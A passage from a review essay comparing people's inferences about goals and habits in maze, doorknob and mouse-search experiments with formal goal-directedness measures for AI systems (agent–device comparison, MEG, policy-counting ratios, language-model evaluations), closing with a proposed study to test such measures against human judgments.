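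Few people predicted a habit but many used one as an explanation, and a single Bayesian observer could make both judgements. Suppose (again with invented numbers) she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent is driving out of habit, in which case he will certainly take the old route, and that a planner would take it by mistake 5 per cent of the time. She expects the old route with a probability of only about 0.15. Once he has taken it, the probability that he is acting out of habit rises to 0.69.

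People's prior for habits may be too low. Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute planning too readily, and they cite a study of virtual mazes in which most people, after repeating a route nine times, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. However, they did not measure how often a real driver in their scenario would have missed the turning. They also note that eight trips along one route might convince a viewer that the driver likes it and so has a reason to stay on it.

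People were also much less likely to think of habits without being prompted. When the instructions mentioned that the driver might have formed a habit, participants' predicted chance that he would miss the shortcut rose with the number of days he had been commuting and levelled off at around one half. The average rank correlation between days and predicted chance was 0.57. When other participants answered the same questions without any mention of habit, it was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

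People thought of habits more readily in a story about a door. A man starting a new job learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. People predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). Their average prediction was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counter-clockwise. In a later version, the average for the man used to counter-clockwise knobs was 33 if he was late and acted at once, and 64 if he hesitated first. People also expected more mistakes from him if he was thinking about a meeting. These predictions are sensible, because haste and distraction do make people rely more on habit.

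When the man did jam the door and trap a colleague inside, 41 people chose among three explanations. If his doorknobs at home turned counter-clockwise, 32 chose habit, 8 chose an accident and 1 chose a wish to trap the colleague. If they turned clockwise, 9 chose habit, 27 chose an accident and 5 chose the wish to trap him. Few people thought he wanted this result, although he knew which way to turn the knob.

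Judgments like these show that adults can describe an action as having no purpose, and that they do so more often when the circumstances make a purpose less likely. The explanation "He was used to turning it this way" also resembles the device descriptions in the formal comparison of agents with devices, because it links a situation directly to a response. But the participants already knew a good deal about the man and never doubted that he was an agent. They were deciding how one of his actions came about.

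### When the movement is the goal

When someone acts deliberately for no apparent purpose, an observer may look for a less obvious goal before concluding that there isn't one. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, found that adults take the movements themselves to be the goal of actions such as dancing, which don't aim at any object or place. A dancer who crosses a room in spirals is trying to produce the spirals, not making a poor attempt to reach the other side.

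In the maze models, the closest equivalent to a movement-based goal is the goal of visiting each square on the path in order, which M3 makes extremely improbable. Schachner and Carey's adults must find movement-based goals more plausible than M3 makes them, at least for actions that look intentional. *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions* hypothesizes that observers attribute these goals when an action is clearly intentional but is not an efficient means to anything else.

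On this hypothesis, an inefficient, winding path should make an observer doubt that a dot is an agent if she is already unsure, as in the last row of the table of invented paths. If she is sure, she should keep that belief and revise the goal she attributes to the dot. The hierarchical model can produce both responses if its list of goals includes ways of moving. But the longer that list, the fewer paths will be evidence against intention, and the harder it will be to find a motion that such an observer would call goalless.

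### Rating how well a mouse searches

Viewers can also judge how well a thing pursues its goal. In *Outcome or Strategy?*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate the intelligence of a cartoon mouse looking for a treat in a maze. The mouse knows the layout of the maze but not where the treat is, so an intelligent search means checking places that are easy to reach and likely to contain it. The researchers generated the films with a planner of the kind used for the student and the food trucks. They could make the planner's choices noisy, make it forget the squares it had checked, or tell it in advance where the treat was, which makes the mouse look lucky to a viewer.

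In the first experiment, 12 people recruited at the University of Waterloo watched 30 films. In the second, 30 people online watched 40 films, half of which stopped before the mouse found the treat. These were some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Mouse | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Searches optimally and finds the treat soon | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Searches optimally but is unlucky | 4.6 | 4.1 |
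| Searches less well but has advance knowledge | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Makes occasional poor choices | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Highly forgetful and nearly random | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The in-person group rated the mouse on its strategy and gave it almost no credit for luck. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the researchers' ranking of the search strategies, compared with −0.49 for the number of squares the mouse revisited and −0.42 for the number of moves it made. The ranking lost this advantage online, where its correlation with the ratings was 0.55, compared with −0.59 for revisits alone.

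The online average combined two groups of raters. Nineteen of the 30 people rated strategy, giving the same marks to lucky and unlucky mice that searched equally well. The other 11 rated outcomes, giving lucky mice about 1.5 points more than unlucky ones. If the film stopped early, these 11 rated good and bad choices the same. *Plans or Outcomes*, a later paper by Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, reports three experiments in which people used both kinds of evidence and judged the mouse's plan even when they had not seen the result. The weight each person gave to plans and outcomes was related to how well they did at cognitive reflection, which means stopping to check an intuitive answer.

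These ratings measure intelligence, which is different from goal-directedness, although they look more like the output of a goal-directedness measure than any other judgment described so far, since they are graded and depend on how efficiently a system pursues something. The nearly random mouse got a low rating for searching badly, and nothing in the task suggested that it might not want the treat. A measure of how well the goal predicts the behaviour would give that mouse a score close to zero, so it would not distinguish a very poor searcher from something that wasn't searching.

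The two quantities can also differ in the opposite direction when success looks like luck. The goal of reaching the square where the treat is hidden better predicts the path of a mouse that already knows where the treat is than the path of a mouse that has to look in several rooms first. But the in-person group gave the knowing mouse the lower rating because, as far as they could tell, it had guessed.

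### How far the maze results carry over

The high correlations in the maze experiments support a particular account of how people expect a goal-directed thing to move. That account supplies only one of the three terms that the upper level of the hierarchical model compares. The viewer also needs expectations about how objects move, how animals move when they want nothing in particular, and how common each kind of thing is. The maze experiments measured none of these.

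Suppose the viewer in the invented example expects a sliding object to repeat its last move with probability 0.7 instead of 0.95, as it might on a rough floor. The probability that the dot going straight to A is intentional then rises from 0.03 to 0.30, although the intentional explanation has not changed. The probability that the dot going round the wall is intentional is still 0.99.

The case for rational inference is therefore strongest when an obstacle or a change in the world gives a planner a reason to do something that a simpler thing would be unlikely to do. Infants' expectations about jumps and adults' predictions about shortcuts and doorknobs are evidence of this kind, and they change in the expected direction when the circumstances do. On an open floor, people may rely on cues that the maze models leave out, such as which way a shape points and whether it has eyes. Viewers in these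 studies did not report how probable they thought it was that a moving thing had any goal at all, so their answers cannot be compared with a model's as closely as the ratings of A, B and C were.

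## What do formal goal-directedness measures compute, and how much mathematics do they share with the human models?

The maze experiments did not show how people expect something without a goal to behave. Formal measures of goal-directedness define how such a thing behaves. Each measure compares how well a goal accounts for a system's behaviour with how well a goalless description does, and much of their disagreement comes from using different goalless descriptions.

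### Agents and devices on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested their measure on a yellow triangle that an experimenter moves up, down, left or right through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The measure then gives the probability that the triangle is an agent heading for one of the balloons rather than a device that reacts to its surroundings.

A device's action in this maze can depend only on what is in the cell ahead and which way the device last moved. Six possible cell contents and four directions make 24 situations, and a device is a rule that assigns an action to each, such as turning when there is a wall ahead. The system's rule isn't known in advance, so the measure averages over all the rules, including noisy ones. This average gives an action a probability of (n + 1)/(T + 4) if the system has taken it n times in T earlier visits to the same situation. The first action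 in a new situation therefore gets 1/4, the same as a random guess. If the system repeats that action, its probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7, so the device description soon predicts any system that acts consistently in each situation.

For the agent description, Orseau and colleagues solve one planning problem per balloon, much as in the maze models. Their agents are not softmax planners but "ε-greedy" ones, which take one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and otherwise choose evenly among the rest. The measure averages over the four balloons and over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so nobody has to estimate ε in the way that Baker and colleagues had to estimate β. Bayes' rule with equal priors does the rest:

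P(agent | path) = P(path | agents) / [P(path | agents) + P(path | devices)].

The next table gives negative log-likelihoods. Each is the natural logarithm of the probability of the whole path under a description, with the minus sign removed. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the description with the lower value by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
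|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | below 0.001 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | below 0.001 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | above 0.999 |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | above 0.999 |
| Random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

Guessing at random among four actions gives a negative log-likelihood of 1.39 per step, or 34.7 over the 25 steps of circling, so the agent description does worse than guessing and the device description does far better. If the circle repeatedly put the triangle in the same four situations, the formula above would give the device description a negative log-likelihood of about 18.1, close to the figure in the table. The published numbers for the wall-follower do not quite agree with each other, because the two log-likelihoods differ by 25.5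 while the paper lists a log posterior of 17.2. On either figure, the probability that it is an agent is below one in ten million.

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 were enough, yet the evidence for an agent is stronger than on the straight path to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the poor route. For the hundred random steps, both descriptions do slightly worse than guessing, which would have a log loss of 138.6. The measure still assigns a probability of 0.92 to a device because it assumes that one of the two descriptions is right. It has no category for something animate without a particular goal, which Baker and colleagues' three-way model includes.

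The switching path is the closest link to the human experiments. The triangle sets off towards the magenta balloon, turns before reaching it and goes to the green one. Agents with one fixed goal explain this badly, with a score of 92.1, and the device description would be preferred. Orseau and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues for the point that people often switch goals in the middle of a path, so they add a prior that allows switching. The score falls to 30.3. Their update rule is the one in M2, the maze model with changing goals, except that γ, the probability of drawing a fresh goal, is 1/(t + 1) at step t instead of a constant. By the twentieth step it is about 0.05. The values that best fitted people's ratings were 0.25 and 0.65, so this prior implies far fewer goal changes than Baker and colleagues' participants seem to have expected.

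### Where the agent–device comparison is weakest

The little maze avoids several difficulties with the general definition, in which a device can be any computer program and each extra bit of a program's length halves its prior weight. One such program is an interpreter that takes a goal and plans for it. Any agent can then be described as a device by adding at most the interpreter's length, so the distinction between agents and devices largely collapses. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a prior that also penalises long computations. This favours the agent description too much, because its planning isn't penalised, so they compensate by making each extra bit in a goal's description count double. They give no reason for doubling in particular, and it penalises sensible goals as well as contrived ones.

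Contrived goals are a problem, as they were for the maze models. A reward for exactly the squares on the observed path explains the path very well, and only the penalty on long descriptions counts against it. A goal so vague that every action achieves it is less of a problem. An agent with a constant reward finds every action equally good and, by the paper's definition, chooses among them uniformly at random, so this goal predicts every path exactly as well as random guessing does. Orseau and colleagues picked the four possible goals by hand, so their experiments test neither case and don't show that the measure could find a goal that nobody had listed.

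The ε-greedy agent is also a narrow model of an agent. The intentional stance allows for false beliefs, and an agent acting on a false belief makes mistakes that are consistent with each other. Under this measure, the agent that spent its key on the first of two doors in Alanqary and colleagues' gem maze would look like an agent with a high rate of random error. The general definition does let an agent be uncertain about its environment and learn, but the agents in the experiments know the whole maze. Orseau and colleagues also present devices as a counterpart of Dennett's physical stance and set his design stance aside, yet a rule such as "turn when facing a wall" describes how a thing is designed to work, not its physics.

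### Better than random

MacDermott and colleagues start from a policy where Orseau and colleagues start from a path, and they replace the devices with the simplest alternative there is, a system that chooses at random. In a Markov decision process, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k) ) ],

where π is the system's actual policy, π_β is a softmax policy for the goal in question, k is the number of actions available, and the sum runs over the decisions that the system makes. E stands for the average over what the system does. The formula gives β its most favourable value.

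The softmax policy follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose we assume only that a system achieves a certain average utility. Many policies would achieve it, and the principle is to choose the most random of them, because any other choice would add assumptions about how the system errs. In an MDP, these most random policies are the softmax policies, with one value of β for each level of average utility. Baker and colleagues use a softmax policy because people seem to expect agents to be roughly efficient, while MacDermott and colleagues derive a similar formula without reference to people.

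For the mouse that goes towards the cheese four times in five, the best β makes the model policy do the same. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, because the model predicts every choice with certainty.

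In the maze models, the meaning of a given β depends on the units of utility. Choosing β separately for each case removes this dependence. At a fixed β of 1, the model would predict the perfect mouse better if the cheese were worth 2 (log-probability −0.018) than if it were worth 1 (−0.13). With β free, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. β is also a property of the system itself in MEG, whereas in the maze models it is part of the viewer's model of the dot.

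#### Soft value iteration

When there are many decisions in a row, the two lines of research plan differently. In Baker and colleagues' model, the value of a square is the average of the values of its actions, weighted by how often the dot takes them. MacDermott and colleagues use soft value iteration, in which the value of a state is

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σₐ exp(β × Q(s, a)).

The soft value is the same weighted average plus a bonus for the randomness of the choice, so a state with several good options is worth more than a state with one. In the earlier example, the dot is on the square next to the goal and can step onto the goal or stay put, with a reward of −1 either way. With β = 1, Baker and colleagues' value settles at −1.28 and the dot steps onto the goal with probability 0.78, while the soft value settles at −0.54 and the probability falls to 0.63. The soft planner stays put more often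 because staying leads to another choice, which adds its own bonus. The two planners behave identically in a single decision, but over a whole maze they behave differently at the same β, so a β that fits human ratings has no direct meaning in MEG.

The algorithm starts with a guess at β, computes the soft values backwards from the last step, and compares the model policy's average utility with the system's. It raises β if the system's average is higher and lowers β if the system's average is lower. The fit has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. At the peak, the model policy and the system have the same average utility.

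If the goal is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the utility function along with β. MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a small neural network that takes a state as input. The function being maximized may then have more than one peak, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

#### The CliffWorld tests

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid 4 squares high and 10 wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between the corners is a cliff. With probability 0.3, the wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended.

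One test used ε-greedy policies with increasing proportions of random steps. The score for the true goal was 2.4 with 10 per cent random steps, 0.20 with 50 per cent and 0.003 with 70 per cent. The scores for the best goal the algorithm found were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10. Both sets of scores fall as randomness increases, as they should, but the true goal's score is surprisingly low even at 10 per cent, given that an optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8. This is probably because a softmax agent hardly ever makes a disastrous mistake, while an ε-greedy agent's random steps are as likely to take it off the cliff as onto a slightly longer route. To allow for the falls, β has to be so low that the model predicts little about the agent's other steps.

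In the other test the policy was always optimal, and the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Length of goal region | Score for the true goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues read the middle column as a decline, though the last row goes slightly against this. More policies achieve an easier goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence that the system was trying. The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like a good policy for a narrower goal. In the top row, the best goal found scores below the true one, which shows that the search stops short of the maximum.

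#### What MEG depends on

MEG has no prior over goals. When the goal is unknown, it uses whichever goal in a given class best predicts the system's behavior, so the choice of class takes the place of the goal prior used in inverse planning. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal may refer to the system's own actions, just as any path through the maze fits the goal of visiting that path's squares in order. They avoid this by defining goals over other variables, such as states. If the researcher then leaves out a variable that the system's goal depends on, the score can be misleadingly low.

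The human models and the formal measures treat intermediate goals differently. M3, the maze model with subgoals, penalizes an explanation for each subgoal it adds. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, on their measure, a system scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the final ones, provided that its actions affect the final ones only through the intermediate ones. So a system that aims at some state of affairs next week must score at least as high for the state of affairs tomorrow. Researchers therefore don't have to watch the system for a week, but a high score can't tell them which of the two states it ultimately aims at.

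The score covers only the situations that the system actually meets. Two nearly identical policies that differ in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, as well as observing the one being measured. MacDermott and colleagues are right that a set of recorded paths can stand in for the policy, but a small set tends to give too high a score. They call the estimate unbiased, which is true for a fixed β, but the algorithm fits β to the sample. For example, a mouse that chooses by coin toss has a true score of 0. After one observed trip, the best β predicts its choice perfectly, so it scores 0.69. With ten trips, the average error falls to about 0.05.

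In their critique *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) remove the cheese from the mouse's grid and argue that wandering then becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, so that every agent is goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is 0 in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proof may cover a stone that craves cheese, but doubt that it covers a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. The proof does in effect cover the mouse, because it works whenever all policies earn the same utility, and then the only model policy is the random one.

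Their other objections are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese could want this piece, any cheese, or just food, and its behaviour on the grid fits all three. They also place two mice on the grid, each reacting to the other's choice, and point out that the formula assumes there are no other agents in the environment. Ullman and colleagues faced the same problem in their films of helping and hindering, and solved it by building the small agent's planning into the large agent's. That is feasible for two cartoon agents in a maze, but the computation grows quickly as agents reason about each other's reasoning.

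### The fork, scored

The fork in the wall shows how close MEG is to inverse planning, and where they part. Going round the wall cost 10 if the goal was A and 12 if it was B, and going through the gap cost 11 and 8. Hold β at 1 for the moment and score the dot that goes round, without the step that picks the best β. The prediction for A beats guessing by 0.38. The prediction for B falls short of guessing by 3.33. The gap between them, 3.71, is the logarithm of the odds that inverse planning gives for A over B, and it leads back to the same posterior of 0.98. In general, if both use the same planner and the same β,

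P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × exp(score of the goal at β).

The guessing term is the same for every goal, so it cancels when inverse planning compares the goals' scores with one another. It doesn't cancel in MEG, which compares each goal with guessing.

MEG, however, lets β vary. For a dot that always goes round the wall, the best β for goal A is infinite. The model then always takes the better route to A, predicts the dot perfectly and scores 0.69. Going round is the worse route to B, but MEG also allows negative values of β, which describe a system that prefers bad actions to good ones. At minus infinity the model always goes round, so it again predicts the dot perfectly and scores 0.69. MEG therefore gives both goals the same maximum score, whereas a person watching the dot would be almost sure that its goal was A.

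MacDermott and colleagues anticipated this result and defend it. They interpret the score as how unlikely it is that the system did so well or so badly by accident, and they consider reliably avoiding B as hard as reliably reaching it. They also mention a signed version, which multiplies the score by −1 when the system does worse than a random policy would. The unsigned score here is 0.69 for both goals, but the signed scores differ. If the goal is A, a randomly moving dot would incur an average penalty of 10.5 and this dot incurs 10, so its signed score is +0.69. If the goal is B, the random dot would incur 10 and this dot incurs 12, so its signed score is −0.69.

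The unsigned score also ignores the length of the detour, unless both routes are equally long. When the routes differ in length, some β, positive or negative, can match any frequency of going round, so a dot that goes round 73 per cent of the time scores 0.11 for both A and B. When the gap is moved so that both routes to B have length 12, no β changes the model's choice probabilities for B, and a dot that always goes round scores 0.69 for A and 0 for B. If the gap is closed, the dot has only one route and scores 0 for both.

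Orseau and colleagues' measure has a similar problem at the fork. Its formula averages over every ε, including values near 1, which describe an agent that nearly always avoids the best action. With only two options, avoiding the best route to B is the same as taking the best route to A. Both goals therefore have a likelihood of one half after one trip round the wall and 1/(n + 1) after n trips, so the formula can't identify the dot's goal however many trips it makes. On the full grid the problem mostly goes away, because an agent that avoids the best of four actions divides its choices evenly among the other three. Each step that is best for A but not for B then favors A by three to one.

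### Counting the goals that a policy would serve

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, leave the particular goal out altogether. They ask how many goals a policy would be good for. To do so they compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One picks any policy, each with equal probability. The other picks a random reward function, with a value drawn evenly between −1 and 1 for every state or transition, and then takes a policy that is optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is a ratio:

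G(π) = P(π | drawn by way of a reward) / P(π | drawn directly).

Suppose there are three squares in a row. From the first, a system can stay or move to the second. From the second, it can stay or move to the third, which is a dead end. This gives four policies, and a direct draw gives each a probability of 1/4. Now suppose each square has a random reward, with all six orderings of the rewards equally likely, and a far-sighted planner settles on the best square it can reach. Each of the two policies that leave the first square is optimal for two orderings, a probability of 1/3, and each of the two that stay there is optimal for one, a probability of 1/6. Dividing by 1/4 gives a ratio of 1.33 for leaving and 0.67 for staying. The policies that keep options open score higher because they are optimal for more goals.

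A variant gives reward to only a few states or transitions and almost none to the rest. Xu and Rivera call such reward functions sparse and use sparseness as a stand-in for simplicity. An agent with a sparse reward has to plan many steps ahead, so policies sampled this way should be more far-sighted.

At the fork the ratio is always 1, because if rewards are random, each route is the better one half of the time, and a direct draw also picks each route half of the time. The measure doesn't use the letters in the corners, and it can't identify which one the dot is heading for.

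Nobody can list all the reward functions of a realistic system, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by generating equal numbers of policies with each method and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, then G = p/(1 − p). In the toy case, a policy that leaves the first square has p = 4/7, so G is again 1.33.

The main test used 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, where the system could always choose to stay where it was. The best predictor of a policy's origin was whether it stayed put, followed by the number of states reachable along its path, which agrees with the toy case. The test also showed how much the measure depends on the environment. When each action led to random states, nearly all policies were about equally likely to be optimal, and the two methods of drawing policies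 became hard to tell apart. The classifiers also could not separate sparse from ordinary rewards in these environments.

Results were mixed in a larger environment, a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger. Classifiers trained there correctly rated policies with a real taxi goal as reward-driven. But when Xu and Rivera altered 70 or 80 actions in working taxi policies so that the taxi went in loops, the classifiers rated the broken policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera report this as a failed test, and call their attempts to confirm that the classifiers measure goal-directedness inconclusive.

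In their final experiment, they fine-tuned copies of a language model, Llama-2-7B, on mathematics problems, with a training signal that covered every token (a word or piece of a word), ten random tokens, or one random token. A classifier using the models' internal activations correctly ordered the three conditions on a different set of problems, which is evidence that sparse training leaves a recognisable trace. Whether the trace has anything to do with goals depends on an analogy between a sparse training signal and a sparse reward, which the experiment doesn't test.

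### The four side by side

| | Inverse planning (Baker and colleagues) | Orseau and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues | Xu and Rivera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of an action, given a goal | Softmax over planned costs | Best actions with probability 1 − ε, others share ε | Softmax over soft values | Optimal or nearly optimal for the goal |
| Noise | One β, fitted to people's ratings | ε averaged out | β chosen to predict the system best | None, or a random amount |
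| Prior over goals | Equal over marked places, with changes or subgoals | Equal over four balloons, with changes; in general, shorter descriptions favoured | None; a given goal, or the best in a class | Random rewards, spread over all states or only a few |
| Alternative to having a goal | None | Average over reactive rules | Random actions | Policy drawn at random |
| Input | One path, or several | One path | A whole policy, or many paths | A whole policy |
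| Output | Probability of each goal | Probability of an agent | Advantage over guessing, from 0 up | Ratio from 0 up, with 1 as neutral |

Most of the shared mathematics is in the first row. All four methods plan for a goal and then compute how probable the system's behaviour would be for such a planner. Orseau and colleagues come closest to completing what Baker and colleagues proposed, because they apply Bayes' rule first to goals and then to kinds of explanation. Xu and Rivera show that their ratio is a rough version of the same calculation, with randomly drawn policies replacing the devices and random rewards replacing the balloons. They remark that the original is more elegant.

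The differences in the second row affect how the scores should be read. Averaging over noise levels, as Orseau and colleagues do, lowers a goal's score when the goal allows for levels of competence that the system did not show. MEG uses the best-fitting β without this penalty, so it can never be negative unless the researcher adds a sign, and it tends to score small samples too high. A single β fitted to people's ratings describes what an observer expects, and it can do so accurately even when the system behaves differently.

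In practice, the methods differ most in their input. Baker and colleagues' participants inferred a dot's goal from a single path, and Orseau and colleagues' measure also uses a single path. Other measures need a whole policy, which includes what the dot would do on squares it never reached.

### Measures since 2024

MEG and the agent–device comparison both mix up wanting and being able, as the mouse with a poor nose shows. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them. They define goal-directedness as

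GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the system's abilities − random performance).

A system scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, 0 if it does no better than chance, and below 0 if it does worse than chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and that random choice gives 15 centimetres. The model measures the blocks imprecisely, but well enough that it could reach 18 centimetres. If it builds a tower of 17, it scores 2/3. A model that measures less well and could reach only 17 would score 1 for the same tower.

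It is hard to estimate what the system could have done. Everitt and colleagues test each model on the parts of the task separately, for instance by asking it only to estimate a block's height, and then simulate how well someone with those skills would do on the whole task. The models they tested in spring 2025, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little. These models are several generations old, so the scores are better evidence about the method than about current systems. Like MEG with a known goal, the formula takes the goal as given, so it cannot identify which goal a system has, the only question inverse planning answers.

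*Agents and Devices* and MEG both judge goal-based accounts by comparing predictions, but other work uses different criteria. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs about hidden states and acting optimally on them. A POMDP is the kind of decision problem faced by the student looking for lunch. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show that a form of Bayesian updating applies to states that combine belief-like and desire-like features. The food-truck model also infers beliefs and desires jointly, but it does so to match people's ratings, which neither of these papers tries to do.

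Inverse planning assumes a known environment and infers the agent's goal from its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that the reverse inference is also possible: the policy of an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals determines a model of its environment, within a bounded error. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who does not know the agent's model of the world, and studies which actions the observer cannot rule out once circumstances change. The maze models, Orseau and colleagues' experiments and MEG all give the observer and the agent the same world, so their scores do not account for this uncertainty.

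Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the maze experiments with a modern AI system in place of the dot. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they placed a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in grids from 7 to 15 squares wide, told it to reach a goal square, and compared each of its moves with the best possible ones. Its accuracy fell as the grids grew and the walls became denser, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. Probes, which are small programs trained to read information from the model's internal activations, recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A purely behavioural measure could not distinguish a model with a wrong map from one that wasn't pursuing the goal.

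Some grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up on 17 per cent of its trips, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves led towards the key. These moves count as errors when compared with the optimal policy. An inverse planner that allows subgoals would infer that the model was trying to get the key, given enough such trips from different starting points.

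## How could a measure be tested against human judgments, and what would agreement show?

Orseau and colleagues wrote in 2018 that comparing their measure with human judgments would be informative, and they already had a small maze and a handful of short paths they could have shown people. Nobody seems to have made the comparison since. A search of preprint servers, PubMed and the web up to October 2026 found no study in which people judged the same behaviour that a goal-directedness measure scored, but the search was not exhaustive and may have missed one.

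### What researchers have compared instead

Researchers who propose measures usually check them on behaviour whose origin they know. MacDermott and colleagues made policies more random and confirmed that MEG fell. Xu and Rivera point out that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera used larger environments, but they still tested whether a classifier could recognise policies they had produced in a particular way. These checks show that a score responds to what the researchers varied, but they can't show whether the score for a wall-following triangle is right, because nobody knows the right score in advance.

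Some studies come close to testing a measure of agency against human judgments. Kryven and colleagues compared a ranking of search strategies with people's ratings, but people were rating a mouse's intelligence. Bigelow and Ullman (2022), in *People's evaluation of programs that drive agents' behavior*, taught 200 people, most of whom had no programming experience, a simple block language that controls a maze-solving robot. The participants then judged which program was better in each of 18 pairs, but they were not asked whether the robot had a goal. They considered the program as well as the robot's behaviour, and they cared about which other problems the program would solve.

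A project page from IGERT, an American graduate training programme, describes virtual agents that navigated, ate, and started or avoided fights. Viewers identified the agents' hidden states correctly 52 per cent of the time, twice the chance rate. The states the programmers had built in defined the correct answers, and the study used no measure of agency.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) tests how well a machine attributes goals to an agent it watches. In one test, the agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, always in roughly the same spot. The objects then change places, and the machine succeeds if it expects the agent to go to the same object instead of the same spot. The expected answer comes from research on infants. The benchmark doesn't score how goal-directed the agent is.

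### Showing people and the measure the same paths

Nobody seems to have run this test or published a design for it, so the one proposed here is untried. People would watch a set of gridworld paths, and researchers would score the same paths with the measure. The paths that Orseau and colleagues used are a good start because their scores are already public.

Viewers' ratings and MEG should be based on the same evidence. A viewer normally sees one trip, while MEG is computed from a whole policy or many paths. Researchers could show each viewer ten trips by the same mover and compute MEG from only those ten. The trips should also be about equally long, because MEG can keep rising with the number of decisions, while a rating on a fixed scale cannot. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and note that a larger decision problem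 gives more opportunity to see that evidence.

Their interpretation also makes it unclear which human rating MEG should match. An amount of evidence seems to correspond to whether the mover has a goal, but the measure's name suggests how strongly the mover pursues one. Viewers should answer separate questions about whether the mover has a goal, how strongly it pursues that goal, and what the goal is. They would first estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that the mover was trying to do anything at all. They would see a list of balloons only after that, because the list itself suggests a goal. The list should include "something else" and "nothing".

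An existing animacy scale would not do for the "whether" question, because a thing can look alive without seeming to want anything. The review *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* notes that researchers use "animacy" for everything from a lifelike impression to the attribution of intentions. People can evidently rate bare shapes without a story, though. In *When a Stone Tries to Climb up a Slope*, eight people watched unlabeled moving shapes and rated them from 1 ("clearly lifeless") to 7 ("clearly alive"). Shapes the researchers meant to look alive averaged 5.13, and the others 2.53.

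The "how strongly" question is the hardest to word, because people could take it to mean how much the mover wants the goal or how well it pursues that goal. Datteri (2026) argues that research on the intentional stance towards robots concentrates on beliefs and desires and neglects the attribution of rationality, so it offers little guidance on the second meaning. Separate ratings of effort and skill would help, though MEG measures neither.

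Asking viewers to bet on the mover's next step would come closer to what MEG measures. Suppose one group spreads 100 points over the possible steps, and another does the same after hearing that the mover may be heading for the blue balloon. If the first group puts 40 points on the step that the mover then takes and the second puts 70, knowing the goal has improved the prediction by log(0.7/0.4), or 0.56. This calculation has the same form as MEG, but uses the first group's forecast in place of random choice. The first group may already have guessed a goal, so its forecast may not be free of assumptions about goals, but it would show how far people's expectations are from the random choice that MEG assumes.

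#### Leaving out the story

The instructions should refer to a moving shape and not mention aliens. *Human agency beliefs influence behaviour during virtual social interactions* (2017) cites brain-imaging studies in which people's brain activity depended on whether they believed a virtual partner was a human or a computer program. In *Contingency Is Not Enough*, Beier and Carey (2013) had infants and adults watch an unfamiliar object respond to an experimenter as if in conversation. The exchange alone was not enough to make viewers treat the object as an agent, and the social context also guided them. An experimenter who talks about the triangle as if it were a person may therefore influence the ratings as much as a written story would.

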